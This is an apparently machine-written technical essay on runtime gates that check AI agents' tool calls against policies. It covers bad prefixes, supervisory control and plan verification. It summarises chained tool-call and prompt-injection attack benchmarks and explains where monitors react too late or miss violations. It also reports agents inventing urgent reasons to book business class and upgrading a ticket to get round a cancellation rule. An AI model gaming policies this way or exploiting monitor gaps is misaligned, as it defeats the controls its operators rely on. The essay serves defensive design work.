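# Blocking an AI agent's step: when every continuation violates the policy, or when a likely one does

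## Judging an agent's step by what can follow it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. Given a task in plain language, it picks an action, receives the result and picks the next action, until it stops or runs out of time. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) stress in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that the model decides during the run which actions to take, in what order and how many, so the same agent may handle the same task differently on another run. The agent acts through tools, such as a database query, a web search or an email client. A tool call is one use of a tool together with its arguments, such as using the email client to send a particular text to a particular address.

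A gate sits between an agent and its tools, checks each proposed action before it runs, and allows or refuses it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built such a gate, FORGE, in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. It runs outside the agent and treats the model as an untrusted source of requests, so its protection does not depend on the model detecting an attack or following an instruction. A gate can also use facts that the model never receives. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes violations that a model cannot reliably detect from its own history, because the tool responses in that history carry no policy information.

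The gate compares each request with a policy, which is a set of written rules about what a run may and must contain. Some rules concern a single action, such as a ban on payments above a certain sum. Others concern sequences and are harder to enforce. As Kaptein and colleagues point out, a database read is harmless, but a database read followed by an email to an outsider may be a leak, which can't be detected by inspecting either step alone. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives a two-state machine for such a rule. The machine starts in a state that allows sends, moves to the other state at the first file read, and then allows no more sends.

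With agents, the sequences have become a main route of attack. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, worked with STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks that chain individually ordinary tool calls into a harmful result, with a reported success rate above 90%. A separate team tested 20 open-source agent applications and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, of which 302 needed more than one tool. Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, cite that count as a reason to stop checking tools one at a time. (Chris Schneider of Microsoft, the first author there, is not the Fred Schneider of the two-state machine.)

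So a gate has to remember what has happened. It can also reason about what may happen next, and there the designs part ways.

### An office agent with three rules

Take an office agent with seven possible actions. It can read a customer record, search the web, export a copy of some data, delete that copy, place a legal hold (an order to preserve material for a court case), send a message outside the company, and finish. Its employer has written three rules:

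- Rule A: after reading a customer record, the agent must not send anything outside.
- Rule B: the agent must delete every exported copy before the run finishes.
- Rule C: once a legal hold is in place, the agent must not delete anything.

A hold stays in place for the rest of the run. A run that times out counts as finished.

Rules A and C are prohibitions: some action or sequence must never happen. Formal papers call a rule of this kind a safety property, and its mark is that any breach is complete at a definite moment, after which nothing can undo it. Rule B is an obligation, a rule that some action must happen before the run ends. An agent can break an obligation by doing nothing at all. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, ran into both sorts of failure with a travel-booking agent under a company manual. The agents often tried to book business class after inventing an urgent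 reason, which the manual prohibited, or they never booked anything, which left the obligation open. (Usage varies: the five "obligations" in Kekatos and colleagues are rules like "no deletion without earlier approval", and so are prohibitions in the sense used here.)

The rules also interact. Suppose the agent exports a copy and then proposes a legal hold. Placing the hold breaks none of the three rules, but afterwards the agent can only delete the copy, which breaks Rule C, or finish without deleting it, which breaks Rule B. If it waits, time will run out and it will break Rule B. A violation is unavoidable once the hold takes effect, several steps before any rule is broken. A gate that checks only whether the proposed action immediately breaks a rule would allow the hold.

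### Three tests for a proposed step

The prefix *h* is the sequence of actions taken so far plus the one now proposed. A continuation *c* is any sequence of actions and events that could follow *h* until the run ends, and *hc* is the complete run. A gate can apply one of three tests.

Under sound blocking, the gate refuses the step if *hc* violates the policy for every *c*. The formal literature calls such a doomed prefix a "bad prefix", a term that *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) traces to Kupferman and Vardi. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026) use the term "permanent violation" in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*. MENTOR applies essentially this test to real tool calls by working out in advance whether a compliant complete run still exists after each one. It also refuses to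 let the agent finish while an obligation is open.

Under risk-based blocking, the gate blocks the step if the probability of a violation, given *h*, reaches a threshold. Kaptein and colleagues define a policy this way, as a function from the path so far, the proposed action, the agent's identity and the state of the organisation to a violation probability. Some systems, such as ProbGuard by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), instead intervene when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a limit. A limit of 0.8 on safety corresponds to a threshold of 0.2 on violation. ProbGuard's estimate comes from a model of past runs.

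Under what one might call worst-case blocking, the gate refuses the step if *hc* violates the policy for at least one *c*.

For the office agent, the two tests that need no probabilities come out as follows.

| Prefix, with the proposed step last | Does every continuation violate? | Does at least one? |
|---|---|---|
| search the web | no | yes |
| read a record | no | yes |
| read a record, send outside | yes (Rule A) | yes |
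| export a copy | no | yes |
| export a copy, place a hold | yes (Rules B and C) | yes |
| export a copy, finish | yes (Rule B) | yes |
| finish | no | no |

Risk-based blocking lies between sound and worst-case blocking. If every continuation violates the policy, the true probability of a violation is 1, which meets any threshold. If the true probability is above zero, at least one continuation violates the policy. A risk-based gate with correct probabilities therefore blocks every step that a sound gate blocks, and only steps that a worst-case gate would also block. Its threshold matters only in the rows where the two columns differ.

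A prefix is not doomed just because the probability of a violation is near 1. If an agent never deletes its copies in practice, every export leads to a violation. But the agent could still delete the copies after each export, so a sound gate has no grounds to refuse the export.

### Why worst-case blocking refuses nearly everything

The right-hand column of the table has only one "no". Any run that has not ended can still read a record and then send a message outside, so every step except finishing has a violating continuation. An office agent behind a literal worst-case gate could only finish at once. Most of these refusals would also be unnecessary, because the gate can still refuse the outside message when the agent proposes it.

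A restricted form is workable, and Schneider and colleagues published one, the Dynamic Security Control Compositor, in July 2026. Each tool carries a security policy that records, among other things, the most sensitive data it handles (public, internal, confidential or restricted) and whether it can send data out of the organisation. At the start of a session, the system merges the policies of all the tools the agent requests, always keeping the strictest value, and rejects the whole set if the result is contradictory. In their example, a file reader and an HTTP client each pass their own check, but together they would let an agent read an internal document and post it to an outside server, so the session never starts. The system bars combinations of tools that would make a violation possible, so it doesn't check possible continuations one by one.

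Even so, on a catalogue of 32 tools under 16 policies, the default mode blocks 95 of the 120 possible pairs of policies (79.2%) and 95.5% of triples. A looser mode, which lets tools of different sensitivity work together as long as nothing above the public level can leave, blocks 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples. These are shares of the possible combinations, not of real work, and they depend on how the catalogue spreads its tools across the sensitivity levels. In the default mode, the email policy conflicts with every other policy in the catalogue. The office agent, which needs both customer records and a channel to the outside, would be blocked at the start.

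Schneider and colleagues defend the strictness by arguing that a company can recover from a needless refusal but not from a leak. They also suggest splitting a job into smaller sessions, which helps in some cases. For example, an agent that writes to a supplier and only then reads a customer record breaks none of the office rules, and two separate sessions would let it do so. The system's second stage covers what can't be determined from a list of tools. It tracks the most sensitive item the agent has actually touched during the session. In one of the paper's scenarios, it lets an agent query salary data but stops the later cloud upload. This stage works much as Rule A does, because it doesn't intervene until the dangerous step.

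### Two opposite meanings of "sound"

Here, a gate is sound if every refusal it makes is correct under the written policy. Runtime verification, which checks programs while they run, uses the word in the same way. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) defines a monitor as sound if it rejects only runs that violate the property and accepts only runs that satisfy it. Monitors in that framework cannot retract a verdict, so a rejection partway through a run implies that every continuation violates the property. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) applies the same definition to rules with clocks.

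Other writers use "sound" in the opposite sense. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies what happens to a company's rules when software shortens an agent's context, and calls a shortened rule sound if it permits nothing that the original forbids. It counts anything the new rule forbids beyond the original separately, as a loss of usefulness. A gate that is sound in this sense lets no violation through but may block much permitted work.

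Smaragdakis (2016), in *From Soundiness to Soundness*, explains how "sound" came to have two meanings. An analysis is sound when its claims are true, so the meaning depends on what is being claimed. A sound bug detector gives no false alarms, because the claim is that the reported bugs are real, while a sound verifier misses no errors, because the claim is that the program has none. For a gate, the meaning depends on whether the claim is the refusal or the permission, and "sound blocking" means that the refusals are guaranteed to be correct.

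Neither guarantee is useful by itself. Aceto and colleagues note that a monitor can be sound without ever reaching a verdict, and a gate that allows everything never refuses wrongly. At the other extreme, Fred Schneider observes that enforcing a stricter policy also enforces the weaker one, even when the stricter policy permits no execution at all.

Soundness is defined with respect to the written policy, which may differ from what the company intended. A sound gate that refuses the legal hold while a copy exists will let the agent delete the copy and then place the hold, because all three rules permit that order. The company's lawyers might strongly object to it. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy expresses what the user intended. Anand and colleagues use language models to translate manuals into formal rules. They test the translation against sample runs, but concede that agreement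 on the samples does not prove every requirement correct.

### False blocks and missed violations

A gate can make two kinds of error. It can block a step in a run that would have stayed within the policy (a false block), or it can allow steps that lead to a violation (a missed violation). Sound blocking never causes a false block, because it blocks a step only when every possible continuation violates the policy.

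Sound blocking misses no violations of Rule A, provided the gate recognises every record read and every outside message, because breaking Rule A requires an action that the gate can refuse. It can miss violations of Rule B. The gate can refuse to let the agent finish while a copy still exists, but it cannot prevent the agent from running out of time. If the agent exports a copy and time runs out before the copy is deleted, the agent has broken Rule B without taking any step that a sound gate could have blocked.

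In an invented example, 100 runs export a copy and 10 of them time out before deleting it. A sound gate allows all 100 exports, so it has no false blocks and misses 10 violations. A risk-based gate that uses only the average rate assigns each export a risk of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.05, it blocks all of them, which leaves no missed violations but 90 false blocks. Better information reduces this trade-off but doesn't remove it. Suppose 20 of the exports are large and 8 of those time out, while only 2 of the 80 small ones do. A gate that estimates risk by size, with a threshold of 0.2, blocks only the large exports. It prevents 8 violations, misses 2, and falsely blocks 12 runs.

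Kekatos and colleagues found a similar trade-off in recorded data. They replayed runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions meant to hijack them, and checked the runs against generic rules such as "no payment without earlier approval". The recordings contain no approvals, so the rules fired on any risky type of action and served only as a crude signal of danger. They fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the 123 benign runs. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work also involves moving money, the figures were 97.4% and 79.2%. In the travel tasks they were 16.5% and 11.1%. The researchers did not re-run the agents, so the benign figures count runs in which a gate would have refused an action, not tasks that would have failed. They consider the overall benign rate too high for automatic blocking and suggest using the rules to select runs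 for human review.

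## How a monitor proves that no permitted continuation is left

A sound gate cannot check continuations one by one, because there are too many. But most policies depend on only a few facts about a run's past, and two prefixes that share those facts have the same permitted continuations. The gate's designer can therefore search the combinations of these facts once, before any run begins.

### The office policy as a small machine

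For the office agent, three yes/no facts are enough: whether the agent has read a customer record, whether an exported copy is outstanding, and whether a legal hold is in place. That gives eight combinations. Together with a list of how each action moves a run from one combination to another, they form a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. A ninth state, "broken", collects every run that has violated a rule, and no action leads out of it. (Three facts are enough only if a new export overwrites the old copy, so that one deletion clears everything. If copies piled up, the machine would have to count them.)

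The designer then proceeds as follows:

1. Mark every state in which the run may lawfully end.
2. Find the unmarked states from which a single action leads to a marked state, and mark those too.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round adds nothing.
4. Call every state that is still unmarked dead, and have the gate refuse any action that leads into a dead state.

In the office, step 1 marks the four states with no copy outstanding. The next round adds the two states with a copy but no hold, because the agent can still delete the copy. The remaining two states have both a copy and a hold. In these states, as before, the agent can neither delete the copy nor finish without breaking a rule, and no other action removes the copy or the hold. So the search stops, and these two states are dead, as is "broken".

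| Record read | Copy outstanding | Hold in place | Lawful to end now? | State | Actions the gate refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | yes | live | none |
| yes | no | no | yes | live | send |
| no | yes | no | no | live | hold, finish |
| yes | yes | no | no | live | send, hold, finish |
| no | no | yes | yes | live | export, delete |
| yes | no | yes | yes | live | send, export, delete |
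| no | yes | yes | no | dead | (out of reach) |
| yes | yes | yes | no | dead | (out of reach) |

If the agent attempts both the export and the hold, the gate refuses whichever comes second, although neither action breaks a rule. This check takes one table lookup per action during a run.

The search also proves which states can still reach a lawful end. For every marked state, it has found a path to one. No action leads from a dead state to a marked state, so once a run enters a dead state, every later state is also dead, and the run cannot end lawfully however long it continues.

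### Prefixes that settle the verdict

Deleting the dead states leaves a security automaton, which Fred Schneider introduced in 2000 to describe the policies that a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program's execution. Schneider points out that such a mechanism, by definition, has too little information to predict the program's future steps. The search for dead states stays within that limit because it looks ahead only in the policy and doesn't predict what the agent will do.

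But execution monitoring can enforce only safety properties, which Basin (2012) summarises as requiring that nothing bad ever happens on a prefix of a lawful run. Rule B doesn't meet this condition, because "export, delete, finish" is a lawful run, but a run that stops after the export breaks the rule. A timeout after the export can therefore break Rule B even when the gate is sound.

*From propositional to first-order monitoring* (Bauer, Küster and Vegliach, 2013) defines good and bad prefixes for runs that never end. Let *L* be the set of lawful runs and *u*Σ^ω the set of all endless runs that begin with the prefix *u*. Then *u* is a bad prefix if *u*Σ^ω ∩ *L* = ∅, and a good prefix if *u*Σ^ω ⊆ *L*. Every extension of a bad prefix is also bad, so a monitor that reports only good and bad prefixes never has to retract a verdict. A monitor that repeatedly checks whether the run so far satisfies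 the rule may have to. For the rule "*a* until *b*", it reports a violation after *a*, *a*, *a* and then satisfaction once *b* arrives.

Many prefixes are neither good nor bad, so Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* gives monitors three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive.

The monitor judges the whole policy at once, which matters because a gate with a separate monitor for each rule would allow a hold after an export. After those two steps, Rules A, B and C are each inconclusive on their own. Rule B still permits a later deletion, and the agent satisfies Rule C as long as it deletes nothing. Only the combination gets the verdict "false". *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which has one checker per contract. ContrAgent would therefore also allow the hold, unless Rules B and C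 were in the same contract.

The combined check enforces the strictest prohibition that every lawful run obeys, which Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) call the policy's safety closure in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*. In the office, it includes an unwritten rule against having a copy and a hold at the same time.

Rule B has the same form as a standard example in runtime verification, the rule that an acknowledgement must eventually follow every request. As *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* explains, no finite prefix of an endless run settles such a rule, because the acknowledgement may still come or never come. *Comparing LTL Semantics for Runtime Verification* introduced a four-valued logic that divides the inconclusive verdict into "possibly true" and "possibly false", depending on whether the rule would hold if the run stopped now. On endless runs,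 this distinction can be arbitrary. For example, if a flashing light must be on infinitely often, the verdict changes with every flash.

Because agent runs end, a provisional verdict describes whether the run would comply with the policy if it stopped now. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (Gianola, Montali and Winkler, 2026) uses four verdicts for such runs: current satisfaction, permanent satisfaction, current violation and permanent violation. An office run starts in current satisfaction because the agent may stop immediately without violating the policy. An export moves it to current violation, and a deletion moves it back. If a hold arrives before the deletion, the violation becomes permanent.

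### What the check costs

People often write policies as formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), and rarely as automata. LTL adds operators such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always" to ordinary logic. Deciding whether a prefix is bad for an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

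Bauer and colleagues have a short proof, which links the question to satisfiability, the question whether any run at all satisfies a formula. That problem is itself PSPACE-complete. Write X for "next", and let the prefix consist of the steps *u*₀, *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on. The prefix is bad for the formula φ exactly when no run satisfies

*u*₀ ∧ X*u*₁ ∧ XX*u*₂ ∧ … ∧ φ.

This formula holds for exactly the runs that begin with this prefix and obey the policy. Building it takes little work, so the prefix check is no harder than satisfiability. It is also no easier, because a fast prefix check would give a fast satisfiability check. For any formula φ and any single step σ, some run satisfies φ exactly when σ is not a bad prefix for Xφ. Checking whether a recorded run satisfies a formula takes far less computation, because there are no continuations to consider.

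The difficulty comes from the policy rather than the length of the run. A designer can compile the formula into an automaton in advance, and each step then takes the same time however long the run has lasted. The alternative is to call a general-purpose model checker at every step, which solves the hard problem again each time on a longer prefix. Compiling is limited by the number of states, because *n* yes/no facts can give 2^*n* of them. Twenty facts can give about a million states, which a computer searches easily, but forty can give about a trillion.

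Data such as prices make the proof harder because they can take infinitely many values. Gianola and colleagues describe an agent that must always hold the cheapest concert ticket it has seen, and must end up with one particular ticket that costs 100 euros. Once it bookmarks a cheaper ticket, no continuation can meet both requirements, because it may not switch back to the 100-euro ticket. To detect this, their backward search attaches a condition on the data to each state. It starts at the accepting states with the condition "true". It then follows each transition backward and works out which current values allow some next values that meet the condition at the state the transition leads to. During the run, the monitor only has to test the current values against the conditions for the current state.

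This search may never finish, because new conditions can keep turning up. No procedure works for every policy that uses linear arithmetic over the real numbers. Gianola and colleagues prove that the search does finish for some useful classes of policies. One of these classes, which includes the ticket policy, allows only comparisons such as "equal to" or "less than" between numbers, together with lookups in a database whose references do not form a cycle. A complete monitor is impossible for the richer logic of Bauer and colleagues, which can quantify over things like phone numbers. Their monitor is sound but incomplete, so it does not detect some prefixes that have no permitted continuation.

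### Why a sound monitor can be late

Some monitors rewrite the formula instead of building an automaton. After each step, the monitor replaces the formula with what the rest of the run must satisfy, a technique called formula progression. If the result is a contradiction, the prefix is bad. Amjad and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that progression reaches a contradiction exactly when the prefix is bad. The monitor still has to recognise the contradiction, which requires a simplifier that can detect every contradiction.

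Practical simplifiers are weaker. Amjad and colleagues give the example "*a* holds next, or *a* does not hold next", which is always true. A simplifier that looks only at the present moment cannot recognize this until it has seen one more step.

In the office, the delay can last for the rest of the run. After an export and a hold, the remaining formula includes both "eventually delete" and "never delete". Progression leaves both parts unchanged after any action except a deletion, such as a web search. A simplifier that never compares the two parts will therefore miss the contradiction until the agent tries to delete the copy or the run ends. The monitor is still sound, because it refuses only steps that it can show leave no permitted continuation. But it has already allowed the hold, so refusing later steps cannot prevent a violation. A full check for hidden contradictions would find this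 one before the monitor allowed the hold, but it would require the computation described above.

Delays also arise when a monitor considers continuations that the real system cannot produce. Suppose the office agent has lost its permission to delete files. Any export now makes a violation unavoidable, but the automaton still contains the deletion step, so the gate allows the export. Tracking a fourth fact, whether the agent may delete, would solve this particular problem. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) describes the same danger in physical systems, where a machine may have entered a region it can't leave by the time the monitor detects the coming violation.

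Their remedy lets an unverified main controller act only if a simulation shows that its proposed series of inputs leads, within a fixed number of steps, to a state from which a simpler backup controller can keep the system safe. Otherwise, the backup takes over. This prevents the late alarm, but it requires a model of how the system responds to each input. The backup can also override a main controller that would have kept the system safe but whose proposed inputs don't reach such a state in the steps allowed.

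### When events are outside the gate's control

So far, only the agent has placed legal holds. Suppose the legal department can also place one at any time, without going through the gate. The hold is then an uncontrollable event, and "every continuation violates the policy" can mean two things.

On the cooperative reading, a prefix is doomed if nothing the agent and its environment could do together would comply with the policy. An outstanding copy does not doom the run, because the agent might delete it before the lawyers issue a hold. The definition of a bad prefix uses this reading, as does the earlier definition of sound blocking. On the adversarial reading, a prefix is lost if the agent has no strategy that complies whatever uncontrollable events occur. An outstanding copy is enough to make the prefix lost, because the hold might arrive before the agent deletes the copy.

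The adversarial reading has a long history in control engineering. Ramadge and Wonham published the theory of supervisory control in 1987. A supervisor in their sense can disable some events, such as starting a machine, but not others, such as its breaking down. In October 2026, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, applied the theory to language-model agents. Their computation alternates two kinds of removal:

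- Remove every state from which some uncontrollable event leads to a forbidden state or to one already removed.
- Remove every state from which no sequence of steps through the remaining states reaches a lawful end.

When neither removes anything more, the supervisor allows exactly the agent actions that stay within the surviving states. Gu and Zhu show that this supervisor is maximally permissive, meaning it allows every action allowed by any supervisor that is safe and always leaves some way to finish.

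In the office example, we start with the eight unbroken states and ignore timeouts for now. We first remove the two states with both a copy and a hold, because no lawful end can be reached from them. We then remove the two states with only a copy, because a hold by the legal department leads from each of them to a state we have already removed. The four states without a copy remain. Every export leads out of these four states, so the supervisor refuses every export, even the first action of an ordinary run in which the agent would have deleted the copy a moment later.

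If the legal department intervenes between export and deletion in one run out of a thousand, 999 of every thousand refused exports are false blocks. The guarantee holds against all events, but it makes the agent useless for any task that needs a copy. Timeouts have the same effect if they can occur at any moment, although a gate with access to the remaining time could permit exports while there is still time for a deletion.

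The adversarial reading thus lies between sound blocking and worst-case blocking because it assumes that the gate can steer the agent but that everything else will behave as badly as possible.

A company can often make exports possible again by changing the policy or the process. Gu and Zhu count handing the task to a human as a proper way for a run to end. If Rule B allowed the agent to hand a frozen copy to a lawyer and finish, a run with both a copy and a hold could still end without violating the policy, and the supervisor could permit exports again, timeouts aside.

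Computer scientists also describe the adversarial reading as a game in which one side chooses the agent's actions and an opponent chooses the uncontrollable events. Supervisory control requires slightly less than a game that the agent must win by finishing. It guarantees that no event can force a violation, but it requires only that some sequence of events would let the agent finish.

### A Petri-net supervisor for a release agent

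Gu and Zhu's main example is an agent that prepares a software patch, has it tested and scanned, obtains human approval and releases it. They model it as a Petri net, in which places hold marks and an action can occur only if the marks it needs are present. An approval is a mark that the release uses up, so one approval can't authorise two releases. Petri nets can also enforce rules like "never more releases than approvals" for any number of approvals, whereas a finite automaton needs a fixed upper limit. But the backward search still has to list the reachable arrangements of marks, and their number can grow exponentially, although the release net has only 32.

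The policy forbids a release from going live during a freeze, and an incident can trigger a freeze at any time. In the first version, once the agent starts a rollout, the deployment system completes it automatically. If an incident occurs before the rollout finishes, the gate can't stop it. Gu and Zhu found that no safe supervisor for this version allows any deployment, just as none allows an export in the office. The best available supervisor also disables human approval, because the run would get stuck after an approval that nobody can use. When they also treated the reviewer's decision and the test results as uncontrollable, no safe supervisor could keep a way for the run to finish.

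They then split the rollout into two phases. The infrastructure prepares the release, and the agent must make a separate request to publish it. Since the gate can refuse that request during a freeze, 30 of the 32 arrangements survive and the agent can deploy. Publishing during a freeze is the only action the net permits that the supervisor refuses. A prepared release may have to wait for the freeze to end, and the model does not guarantee that it will. The adversarial analysis was useful for design here because it showed exactly where the process lacked a step that someone could still refuse.

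Refusals can also lead to extra model calls, because a refused agent may try again. In a small example, an agent can go directly to its goal or first enter a room, where it can leave safely or propose a forbidden action. Let *a* be the probability that it proposes to enter, and *b* the probability that it proposes the forbidden action once inside. A supervisor that allows entry issues *ab*/(1 − *b*) refusals on average, and one that forbids entry issues *a*/(1 − *a*). With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.9, that is 4.5 refusals against 1. As *b* approaches 1, the first average grows without limit while the second stays at 1.

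Gu and Zhu's "least-intrusive" supervisor minimises this cost. It starts with the actions that the maximally permissive supervisor allows and refuses any that would have a higher expected cost if allowed than if refused, counting everything that follows. In the release example, the agent may run the tests and the security scan in either order, but if it has run only the tests, it tends to demand deployment too early. If the probability of such a demand exceeds 43/60, or about 72%, the least-intrusive supervisor requires the scan first. At 90%, requiring the scan first reduces the expected number of extra refusals from about 4.4 to 1.2.

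"Least intrusive" therefore means fewer wasted calls, which the refined supervisor achieves by refusing safe actions. Running the tests first breaks no rule, so refusing it is not sound in the sense used here. The calculation also depends on an estimate of how the agent behaves and assumes that a refusal doesn't change this behaviour, though a real model may adapt, repeat itself or give up. A wrong estimate cannot make the supervisor unsafe, because the supervisor only removes actions, but it can waste calls. In one of Gu and Zhu's examples, it raises the expected number from 2 to 100.

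The experiment in the paper tests less than the theory covers. A script played the agent and sometimes requested deployment without approval, either because of an injected instruction or by acting too early. Over 10,000 simulated runs at each injection rate, the gate let no unauthorised deployment through and every task finished, but the gate also refused about 1.5 harmless but premature proposals per run. A simulated classifier that blocked injected requests, but not those that were merely early, let through unauthorised deployments in about 15% of runs even without any injection. In all these cases the gate could refuse simply because the approval mark was missing. The simulation contained no incidents, so it never tested the part of the supervisor that looks ahead.

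For a real system, the guarantee depends on how accurately the net models it. If an incident freezes releases and nobody reports it to the gate, the gate will still allow the release. The net also doesn't cover the content of an action, which needs a separate check, so a patch with a hidden backdoor can pass through every approved step in the right order.

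## Why sound blocking seldom fires on open-ended tasks, and where it works

A sound gate checks everything that could follow a step, but for many policies this doesn't change what it blocks. If a policy contains only prohibitions and the agent may stop at any time, the gate blocks exactly those actions that immediately break a rule.

### Stopping keeps every unbroken run lawful

To prove this, let *h* be a prefix that has broken no rule. The agent can finish immediately after *h*. A breach of a prohibition is complete at a definite moment. No such moment occurred during *h*, and finishing doesn't create one, because no rule in the policy forbids finishing. So *h* followed by "finish" is a lawful run, and *h* is not doomed.

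Conversely, if *h* already contains a breach, so does every continuation. A prefix is therefore doomed exactly when it contains a breach. So when the agent proposes an action *a* after a prefix *h* with no breach, a sound gate blocks *a* only if *a* itself completes a breach.

Rule A forbids the office agent to send anything outside after reading a customer record. If a user asks the agent to look up a customer's balance and email it to an outside accountant, the gate allows the lookup and refuses the email. Anyone who knew the request could have predicted the conflict before the lookup. But no rule requires the agent to complete the request, so an agent that reads the record and then gives up has complied with the policy.

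Most open-ended assistants are in this position. Their users ask for many different things, so the company writes a policy that lists what must never happen and leaves out the task. The agent can also give up at any point.

A late refusal protects just as well as an early one here, because the email is never sent. But the company loses the work the agent did before the refusal. The agent has also now read a record, so it cannot send anything outside the company for the rest of the run, even messages unrelated to the customer.

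If a policy contains only prohibitions, a gate needs only a record of the past. The backward search for dead states would find only the state "broken", so a gate that never looked ahead would refuse the same actions. Xiao and colleagues point out that the rules in FORGE, the gate by Palumbo and colleagues, can require an earlier event but not a later one. This doesn't put FORGE at a disadvantage on policies that contain only prohibitions.

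### What makes an earlier refusal possible

The proof requires that stopping breaks no rule and prevents any further breach. An early refusal is possible only where one of these conditions fails.

When the gate blocks a step that doesn't itself break a rule, the reason is usually an obligation. For example, a Rule D added to the office policy could require the agent to send a supplier a confirmation before it finishes. Under Rule A alone, the gate always lets the agent read a record. Under Rules A and D together, it blocks reading until the agent has sent the confirmation, because an agent that reads first can no longer send the confirmation without breaking Rule A, or finish without it without breaking Rule D.

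Rules can also conflict once certain steps have happened, as Rules B and C do after an export and a hold. At least one of the conflicting rules must require an action, since an agent can obey every prohibition by stopping. A company can easily overlook such conflicts when it reviews its policy. ContrAgent, the system by Xiao and colleagues, checks in advance whether any run could satisfy all the rules in its library together. The three office rules would pass this check, because an agent that finishes immediately satisfies them all.

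A deadline can force a refusal several steps before it expires. Suppose the agent must delete an exported copy within three actions and must request permission before deleting it. If it spends the first action on a web search, it must use the second to request permission and the third to delete the copy. A sound gate therefore refuses a second search, even though one action would remain before the deadline. ContrAgent supports the tightest case, where one action requires the agent to make a particular call next, and rejects any other call.

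Budgets work in a similar way. One example rule from Xiao and colleagues allows at most two transfers. On its own, this rule makes the gate block only a third transfer. If the agent must also pay a particular invoice by transfer and has already used one transfer for something else, the gate must block any second transfer that doesn't pay the invoice.

Uncontrollable events can make the other half of the argument fail. Suppose the office agent has queued an outside message that the mail server will send in an hour and that nobody can recall. If the agent now reads a customer record, the message will go out afterward and break Rule A, whether or not the agent stops. The gate can therefore refuse to let the agent read the record, even though the policy contains only prohibitions. This assumes that the run counts as lasting until the server sends the message. If the server only might send it,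 the run could still comply with Rule A, and a gate would have to take the adversarial reading to refuse.

### Free tools leave ways out, and fixed plans remove them

Even with obligations in the policy, a sound gate must allow a step as long as the agent can still finish without violating the policy. Each tool can add a way to do so, sometimes one that nobody intended. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) describes a run from τ²-Airline, a simulated customer service benchmark. The airline's policy allows a cancellation only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance. A user asked an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class and then cancelled both.

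He and colleagues call the upgrade an unintended workaround, but their formal version of the eligibility rule requires only that an earlier lookup show one of the four conditions. An upgrade followed by a new lookup would satisfy it. So even if the policy required the agent to cancel an ineligible ticket, a sound gate would let the run continue because this route is available.

Sound blocking can work in a fixed workflow because the agent has fewer possible continuations. If the office agent can only read a record, email a summary and finish, in that order, then reading the record always leads to a forbidden email, so a sound gate can block the read. If the agent can also abandon the job after reading, the gate must allow the read because one continuation no longer violates the policy.

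SOTERIA applies this idea before the run starts. The agent writes a plan in a small programming language, as a loop-free set of stages connected by tool calls and conditions. A program verifier checks that every path through the plan obeys every rule and that the plan can't get stuck. In one example, a plan looks up a reservation, checks its age and cancels it, but omits a required check that the customer hasn't already flown. The verifier rejects the plan before any tool runs. A gate that checked one call at a time would allow the lookup and the age check and refuse only the cancellation.

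The verifier applies the worst-case test, rejecting a plan if *at least one* path breaks a rule. For an agent with free choice, that test forbids nearly everything. It is practical here because a plan has few paths, and for a plan with a single path it is the same as the sound test. The agent also often produces plans that pass. In tests by He and colleagues, an agent with a library of ready-made procedures and up to eight retries produced a verified plan in 65 of 68 attempts. Without the library, it did so in 38 of 60.

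SOTERIA's strict mode reduces flexibility because the agent may make only the calls that the plan provides for at that point. Suppose a user wants to cancel one reservation and look up another. If the agent tries the lookup just before the cancellation, strict mode blocks it because the plan has no such step. The block is correct under the plan, but it is a false block under the airline's policy, which doesn't prohibit looking up a reservation.

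In the default mode, the plan only guides the agent, and a separate monitor checks each call. The monitor tests prohibitions before a call runs and obligations when the task ends, so it refuses only immediate breaches, and only the plan accounts for later steps. This matters for rules such as the Toolathlon tests' requirement that an agent read back every file it has written. A gate can refuse a write that lacks an earlier read, but it cannot make the agent read the file afterwards by refusing calls. The verifier can require every successful path through the plan to include the later read.

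An experiment by He and colleagues on the airline tasks shows how much the simple monitor contributes. With verified plans and no monitor, the GPT-5.4-mini agent completed 50% of tasks without a violation, and 80% of all its runs were free of violations. With the monitor, these figures rose to 60% and 100%. For Gemini 3 Flash, they rose from 38% to 62% and from 58% to 100%. The 100% was expected because the team used the same formal rules to enforce the policy and to score the runs. The team also corrected some of those rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

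On longer tasks, refusals keep the agent from finishing some of the work. Without a guard, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 13 of 43 Toolathlon tasks, but only 5 of them without breaking a rule. Under SOTERIA, it completed 8, five fewer in total, but all within the rules.

### Refusing at the last moment is often enough

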